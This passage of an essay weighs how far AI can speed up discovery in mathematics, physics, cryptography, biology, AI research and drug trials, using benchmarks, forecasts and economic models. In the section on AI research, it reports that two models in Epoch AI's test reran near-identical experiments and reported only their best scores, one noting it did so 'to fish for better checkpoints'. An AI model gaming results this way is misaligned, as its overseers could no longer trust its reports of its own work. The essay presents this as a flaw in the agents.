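These cases are strong evidence that able people had missed a lot that could be discovered by thought alone. They don't show how often AI succeeds, because companies announce their successes. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each.

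Some of the advantage may also come from more thinking rather than better thinking. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, announced in September, that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". No human team that large has ever worked on a single theorem.

### Fifty calculations in physics

Theoretical physicists also do much of their work without new observations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One is to redo a published black-hole calculation in four dimensions instead of five. Each AI agent attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without.

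| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more answers wrong, then found the errors were in the experts' solutions. Web search made little difference, which suggests the models had memorised much of the literature. Some experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so a few answers may have leaked.

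No agent solved the one problem that required inferring a law from data, which was to find the differential equation behind a given curve. But the intended solution also depended on reading the question's terms loosely, so this single failure is weak evidence that agents generally struggle with such inference.

By October 2026, autonomous agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and they dwell on details that physicists find dull when asked for new problems. The researchers could not measure either tendency.

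*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives some support to this view. AI agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, weaknesses that more data would not obviously have fixed.

### The seeds that came from a clock

Some questions about the world can be answered with data that already exist. A US standard adopted in 2000 includes several elliptic curves, mathematical objects used to protect much of the world's internet traffic. Each curve was derived from a seed, a string of 160 binary digits. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

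Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells the most popular story, in which Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by scrambling a joke sentence, perhaps "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* publicised a prize of about $12,000 for recovering the sentences.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced the prize, wrote his own version of the method and confirmed the result, as he describes in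 *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed of the widely used P-256 curve was the 1,842nd string the generator produced when started with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

The search is small once someone thinks to try clock times. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and none of the listed seeds came later than about the 7,000th string, which leaves roughly 440 billion candidates. A computer checking 100 million a second could get through them in a little over an hour. The chance that any of them would match a given seed by coincidence is less than 1 in 10^36, so one match provides about 121 bits of evidence.

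The published seeds had therefore contained enough evidence for 26 years, but the right hypothesis was missing. Someone who updated perfectly each time another joke sentence failed would have become more doubtful that the seeds came from a sentence, but would still have had to think of the clock as their source. The discovery also almost completely settled the suspicion of a secret weakness. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had chosen its timestamps deliberately, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, too few for the known way of hiding a weakness.

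It is less clear that the discovery required more than human ability. Claude had not been told the misleading story, and nobody gave the problem to cryptographers who had never heard it. The case was also unusually favourable, because someone had made the seeds with a short program, so a short and exact explanation had to exist. Even so, the method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda has found no good reason why half are missing.

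### Existing records in biology

Biological records rarely allow such a decisive check, so a hypothesis drawn from them still has to be tested in a laboratory. In 2025, researchers from Google and Yale used a language model trained on gene activity in individual cells to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was present. In laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the training data, the combination increased a marker of this visibility by about half.

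The same year, José Penadés of Imperial College London gave another Google system, AI co-scientist, a question that his team had spent about ten years answering. The question was how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. Within two days, the system's top suggestion was that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, which his team had confirmed but not yet published. However, the system had an earlier paper by the team that contained part of the answer.

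These cases, like Swanson's prediction about fish oil, show that a correct and useful hypothesis can come from existing records, but they do not show how often this happens. The silmitasertib result came from cells in a dish, so a trial is needed to find out whether the drug combination helps patients.

### Research on AI, where experiments are quick

AI research depends on experiments, but an AI agent can run them itself on a computer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better training method, with 3,000 hours each on graphics processors. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

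After an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and most of that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran almost identical experiments and reported the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation typically shifts a score by one point, a useless method's best score in ten runs will be about one and a half points too high.

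Newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, but they still could not make it work well enough to match the human result. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score among the models. Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

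The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed attempts to a general negative conclusion.

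An agent that abandons a hypothesis after one negative result from a test that often misses real effects is overreacting to weak evidence, much as people did in the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues. Suppose a test detects a real effect only 30 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. A negative result then has a probability of 70 percent if the effect is real and 95 percent if it isn't. That is less than half a bit of evidence against the effect, enough to lower a belief in it from 50 to 42 percent.

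Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same faults. AI reviewers also found many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a better design.

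These results may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR reported that public models' AI research abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Drug development depends on observations that computers cannot yet supply. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase 2, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the historical average. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

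The difference between the phases makes sense if AI has learned from existing data how to design molecules that the body tolerates, but not which biological mechanisms to target. A well-made molecule will still fail if it targets the wrong mechanism. In 2023, for example, the British company BenevolentAI found that its eczema drug was safe but no better than a placebo.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Only about 18 patients received that dose, so a larger trial would have to confirm the benefit. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, and the trial results appeared more than four years later.

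Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, had succeeded in large phase 3 trials. Chemists designed it using software that combined physical simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable.

### Is missing data the reason?

AI has done best where no new observations were needed, as the missing-data view predicts. But those fields differ from the others in another way as well:

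| Work | New observations | How people check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Old mathematical problems | None | Algebra or proof-checking software |
| Physics calculations | None | Comparison with a number |
| Curve seeds | None | An exact match |
| Inventing a training method | Quick experiments | A noisy automatic score |
| Open-ended AI research | Quick experiments | Expert judgment |
| New drugs | Years of trials | The trials themselves |

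When answers can be checked easily and reliably, an agent can try thousands of ideas and discard the wrong ones, and developers can train models on huge numbers of problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. Mathematics and physics also have large written records that models can learn from, whereas companies often don't publish detailed data on drugs that fail. AI might therefore be better at mathematics than at drug development even if both fields had all the data they needed.

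Agents in AI research could collect new data almost at will, which helps to partly separate these explanations. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks with a fixed score on which agents have beaten experts, such as making a small language model train faster. Yet their own agents failed on open-ended questions in the same field, even with budget left. The difference is therefore more likely due to how clearly success was defined, or how well agents judge their own work, than to access to data. A fixed score isn't always enough, though, because Epoch's task had one too.

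In weather forecasting, by contrast, AI forecasts can be clearly checked within days and draw on decades of records. But neither the checks nor the records can make up for missing measurements of the starting conditions.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which questions need new data. Before October 2026, answering the question about the curve seeds seemed to depend on a dead man's memory or a lost archive, which people had searched for without success. Some medical questions that now seem to need a trial may also be answerable from existing records. But finding out whether a new molecule is safe in people would still require a trial, because nobody has taken it yet.

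## Models and forecasts: how much faster discovery would go

A drug trial takes just as long whether the drug took ten years to invent or ten minutes. Computer engineers face the same problem when a faster processor can run only part of a program, and they use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out the gain. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of the time a research project needs, and thinking becomes s times faster. Then

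speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the earlier shopping trip, with travel in place of thinking, p is two thirds and s is 10, so the speed-up is 2.5. If thinking takes no time, p/s is zero and the speed-up reaches its limit, 1/(1 − p).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
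| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies the formula to whole fields. He divides the work into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification and regulation, and expects AI to speed up mainly the first two. In pure mathematics, those two might account for 90 percent of the delay, so progress could be ten times as fast. In commercial aviation, he thinks AI could address perhaps 30 percent, because people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets. Even perfect AI would make progress there only about 1.4 times as fast.

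These shares are guesses, and the limit is very sensitive to changes in the high ones. If the true share in mathematics were 95 percent, the limit would double to 20, whereas raising aviation's share from 30 to 35 percent would increase its limit only from 1.4 to 1.5. Duraisamy also accepts that the shares could change if AI produced tools that sped up the physical work.

The formula describes one project whose steps happen one after another. A field can also run more projects at once. If ten drugs enter trials each year instead of one, about ten times as many will eventually come out, although each takes as long as before. Forecasts about cures often depend on whether the forecaster is thinking of how long each drug takes or how many come out each year.

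### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests treating intelligence as an economist might, by estimating its marginal return, which is the benefit of adding more of it. The marginal return to pilots, for example, is low in an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct experiments.

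He lists five things that would limit it. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own speed. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Legal rules and human habits get in the way. The laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these over time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one on cells.

His forecast for biology follows from four claims:

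1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR or a new kind of microscope.
2. Talent limits how often they happen. The same few people make them repeatedly, often with little money, and many could have come years earlier.
3. Most of them don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.
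4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

The second claim is the weakest. Scientists who have made one great discovery also get better laboratories, students and funding, which could help them make another. Amodei himself says that lack of support from other scientists delayed some discoveries, including mRNA vaccines, and more talent would not necessarily have prevented those delays.

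He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. But he is open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent because a series of experiments may take a minimum amount of time, but the number of series that can run in parallel has no such limit.

His forecast for cancer goes further than his method supports. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, and suggests that AI could cut them by 95 percent or more. At 2 percent a year, a century of progress would cut them by 87 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take about 150 years.

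### From an essay to a share sale

Amodei has repeated the forecast several times in 2026, while worrying more openly about drug approval. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". He also wondered how much making models even smarter would matter once they had solved human biology. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some tests on animals and patients.

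In August, Anthropic's CEO wrote on social media that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Transformer, *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*). In September, he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*).

His boldest statement came in November, in a video for potential investors in Anthropic. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible.

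Amodei was more careful in 2024, when he thought some rare cancers might persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. His new timetable conflicts with his own figure for drug approval. If approval takes seven to eight years, AI has only two or three years to discover all the treatments that aren't already in trials. The forecast therefore depends on much faster trials as well as much better drugs.

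In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) think it is reasonable to discount forecasts from the heads of AI companies, whose optimism helps them raise money. That incentive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

### Too cautious, or "thinkism"?

Some critics think Amodei expects too little. He assumes AI will improve itself, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit what it can do. A critic in an online discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, replies that for most of these bottlenecks, nobody can be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair objection to a firm upper limit, but it gives no reason to expect a way around any particular bottleneck, and a forecast needs some estimate of how many such ways exist.

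In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". On his blog, The Technium, he responded to an essay which claimed that even humans could probably solve certain very hard problems if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly argued that nobody could work out how the body functions just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, and that an AI could not produce working fusion power in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments.

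This is a good argument against the view that discovery would happen overnight, but few people in this debate hold that view without qualification. Amodei writes that when he talks about AI transforming biology, people most often misunderstand him as meaning AI that only analyses data. He means AI that does everything a biologist does, including experiments. Kelly's claim is also too broad, since the origin of the elliptic curve seeds turned out to be something one could discover by reasoning from published numbers.

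His example of the ageing cell is much stronger, because the records it would require don't exist. Transformer makes this argument in detail by comparing cancer with protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on the Protein Data Bank, a large, tidy collection of shapes that biologists had measured over decades. Duraisamy guesses that those measurements took 100,000 years of doctoral students' work.

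Cancer research has no such collection. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and tumour cells send signals to other organs before they spread. Researchers can sample a tumour to learn why it stopped responding to a drug, but measuring what is inside a cell kills the cell, so they can't watch the same cell change. Old laboratory notebooks often leave out variables that later turn out to matter. A better reasoner could recover a missing variable only if something else in the record depended on it.

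### Replacing experiments with thought

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays as slow as before. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, arguing that a clever enough mind would work on the waiting time itself. If experiments become k times faster, the formula changes to

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

With p at 30 percent and instant thinking, discovery could go at most 1.4 times as fast. If experiments also ran three times as fast, that limit would rise to 4.3. So when experiments take most of the time, a modest increase in k speeds up discovery more than any increase in s, and the argument depends on how large k can be.

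One of their suggestions is to replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. The majority result of 15 independent tests, each right 70 percent of the time, is right 95 percent of the time. If all 15 can run at once, they take only as long as one quick test. But their errors have to be independent. Fifteen experiments on mice will all mislead in the same way if a drug works in mice but not in people.

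Another is to test many things together and separate their effects by calculation. To learn how each of seven ingredients affects a material, a researcher could make four batches with none of them and four with each one alone, which is 32 batches. With a design that statisticians have used since the 1940s, she needs only eight. Each ingredient goes into four of the eight batches, and each of the other six appears equally often with and without it. The average with an ingredient minus the average without it gives its effect as precisely as the 32 batches would. This works if the effects add up. If two ingredients matter only in combination, eight batches can't separate the effect of that combination from the effect of a third ingredient. Such interactions are common in living things.

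Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building something that works whichever theory is right. Their example is the first GPS satellites, which engineers designed to work with or without Einstein's correction to the clocks. Doctors do something similar when they give an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria without waiting to learn which kind a patient has. The method suits cases with a few known possibilities and an easy way to cover them all. It would not suit giving a patient ten cancer drugs at once, because the patient would get the side effects of all ten.

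Their boldest idea is to build faster instruments, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try, or one that responds to radio instructions. Nobody has shown that these would work. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished $300 million under its $3 billion budget and two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, only about 15 percent faster than planned. Better evidence for their view is that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. But researchers can speed up sequencing by dividing the repetitive work among many machines, which wouldn't shorten a study that has to wait for mice to age.

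Automated laboratories provide a more direct test, because a computer chooses each experiment and a robot carries it out. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues in Britain described a "robot scientist" that worked out what certain yeast genes do. Its strategy cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as picking at random, but it did only about as well as people given the same task. In a 2025 review, *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, Adesiji and colleagues found that such laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler reference strategy, which was often random choice.

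Skilled researchers don't choose experiments at random, so the saving over them is probably much smaller than sixfold, at least for these systems. The savings came mostly from searches with a clear score to improve, where each experiment takes hours or days. Cutting experiments speeds up the answer only if they would otherwise have had to run one after another.

### Trials that wait for the disease

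Clinical trials are the hardest test of the idea that thought can shorten experiments. In his interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and AI may improve that rate. But researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens.

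Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mainly in women after the menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, and testing drugs on them predicts unusually well which ones will work in people. Nearly 84 percent of final-stage (phase 3) trials succeed, compared with about 58 percent across all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

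Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. But Amodei is also thinking of drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. Suppose 6 percent of patients on the existing treatment break a bone within three years. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 11,000 patients to show that a new drug prevents a fifth of these fractures, but only about 500 to show that it prevents four fifths. If the trial of the better drug still enrolled 11,000 patients, enough fractures to show its effect would occur within a month or two, provided that the drug worked at once.

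Bone changes slowly, though, and some side effects take years to appear, so a much better drug could make a trial far smaller without shortening it as much. It is also unclear how often such large effects are possible, and AI-discovered drugs have so far succeeded in phase 2 only about as often as others.

Regulators authorised COVID vaccines after about nine months. The trials went quickly because infections were so common that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. By contrast, a trial of an anti-ageing drug might have to follow people for decades.

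Doctors can sometimes avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome they care about. For osteoporosis, they could measure bone density instead of counting fractures. Teslo reports that getting bone density accepted for this purpose took 12 years, mainly for reasons other than the science. The data were scattered among companies, none of which had much reason to pay for something that would benefit them all, and the approval process was long and opaque.

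She also cites a 2015 study that suggests how much such measurements matter. About 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money.

AI could help find and check new surrogate endpoints, but it would need human data, which come from trials. Teslo therefore wants more small, early trials to learn how drugs behave in the body. She suggests the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator is only notified. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that this gets trials started about twice as fast as in the United States.

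Faster regulatory review would save much less time. According to OpenAI, the median drug spends 8.3 years in clinical development, and the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. The US Food and Drug Administration has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, but trials have become longer. If every step except clinical development were instant, drugs would reach approval only about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

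### Economic models of research

The same logic applies to a whole economy. The economist Chad Jones (not the Benjamin Jones mentioned earlier) calls the slow steps weak links. A laboratory with a hundred times as many ideas but no more microscopes can't test a hundred times as many. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Jones (2026) calculates that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which makes up about a third of the American economy, would raise output by only 50 percent, the same result as Amdahl's law with p equal to one third.

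In a fuller model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation eventually speeds up economic growth, but output is only 4 percent above its normal path after 20 years and 19 percent after 40. These figures cover the whole economy, so a field such as mathematics could still change much sooner.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, expects AI to raise output by at most 0.9 percent over ten years. His calculation leaves out any change in how science works, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within the decade. We therefore can't use it to predict what would happen if AI did transform science.

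Agrawal and colleagues model research itself. They divide it into finding a question, forming an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to test, and testing it. In the search for a drug, for example, the idea might be a family of molecules and the design a particular molecule. They then multiply the four stages:

productivity of science = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In this model, doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles the total, whereas under Amdahl's law a faster stage may hardly matter. Amdahl's law adds up the time each stage takes, while multiplying suits stages that affect how often the work succeeds. In OpenAI's figures, just under 8 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 trials eventually reach approval. If better design raised this to 40 percent, the same trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, but none would arrive any sooner. Even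 if every drug succeeded, the gain would be about thirteenfold.

The model also shows how much depends on the search for ideas. A field with A existing ideas can combine them in 2^A − 1 ways, which for 100 ideas is about 10^30. Agrawal and colleagues assume that scientists can effectively search only a tiny part of this space:

combinations searched = ((2^A)^φ − 1) / φ

In the original model, φ shrinks towards zero, so the number of combinations searched is proportional to the number of ideas, A. For 100 ideas, it is about 69. If AI raised φ to 0.1, it would be about 10,000. For 200 ideas, it would be about 139 in the original model and about 10 million with φ at 0.1.

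They don't explore this possibility. They say it is trivial to produce explosive growth in a model of this kind, so they limit themselves to cases with steady growth. They also assume that human judgment will remain necessary for about another ten years. Their model is useful for seeing where AI might help, but it can't show that progress will stay gradual, because they assumed it would.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

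Most of these models treat the difficulty of research as fixed, but it may be rising. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) compared the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made, using measures such as the density of computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy, and found that research productivity had fallen in field after field. Chip density kept doubling roughly every two years, but a doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

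If researchers find the easiest ideas first, greater intelligence would bring a burst of progress and then a slowdown. A field that suddenly moved ten times as fast would use up its easy ideas ten times as fast. A fall in productivity that used to take 13 years would take just over one, at least at first. Progress would stay that fast only if the supply of intelligence kept growing, which might happen if developers kept building more and better AI.

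The finding depends partly on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues measure it in percentages, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Agrawal and colleagues point out that if we instead measure the amount added per researcher, ideas in the chip industry have been getting easier to find.

The cause is also in dispute. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries. People have said so before, as they did about physics in the 1890s, shortly before it was transformed, and new tools open up new fields with easy discoveries of their own. They suspect instead that the way people organise science has become less efficient. If they are right, a cleverer mind could slow science further by producing more of what already holds it back.

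### More papers, less understanding

Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2025 essay begins with a paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most measures scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s about as highly as those from the 1910s, even though far more people now work in science. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no single measure of this kind is reliable, but several suggest the same conclusion.

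Narayanan and Kapoor think the flood of papers may be part of the cause of slow scientific progress. Nobody can read everything, so researchers concentrate on work already famous, and new ideas have trouble getting noticed. Universities reward people for publishing often, which favours safe projects. AI makes papers easier to produce and could strengthen both effects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, borrows the comparison and argues that these institutional problems come before any technology.

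*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, describes a study by Hao, Xu and colleagues that somewhat supports this concern. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics they covered was 4.6 percent narrower, and scientists followed up on one another's work 22 percent less. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused all of this, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it and AI may suit topics that already have plenty of data.

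Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will provide answers without understanding. They retell the mathematician William Thurston's story of proving, as a young man, the most important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Others then left the subject, although many interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and he had already proved the results that would have earned other people credit.

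According to Narayanan and Kapoor, mathematicians think tools that prove theorems automatically miss the point, and have repeatedly said they would rather have tools that improve human understanding.

In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one commenter pointed out that it describes systems like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it disputes concern very different future systems. A system that could read and judge every paper would not have to concentrate on famous ones. AI can also look for errors, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hope. In the physics test, it found mistakes in the experts' solutions.

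Mathematicians can still try to understand an answer that came from AI. After AI helped to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Tao wrote an explanation of it, and Shpilka did the same for the faster method of multiplying matrices. Both results gave mathematicians something new to study. The damage Thurston saw was that young researchers stopped entering a field, and it is too early to know whether that will happen in these subjects.

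Understanding also matters more in some fields than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is the goal of pure mathematics but may not be the goal of forecasting weather or making new materials. A drug that works helps patients even if nobody knows why it works. Researchers who want to improve the drug or predict who will have side effects will usually get further if someone does know, though eventually that could be an AI.
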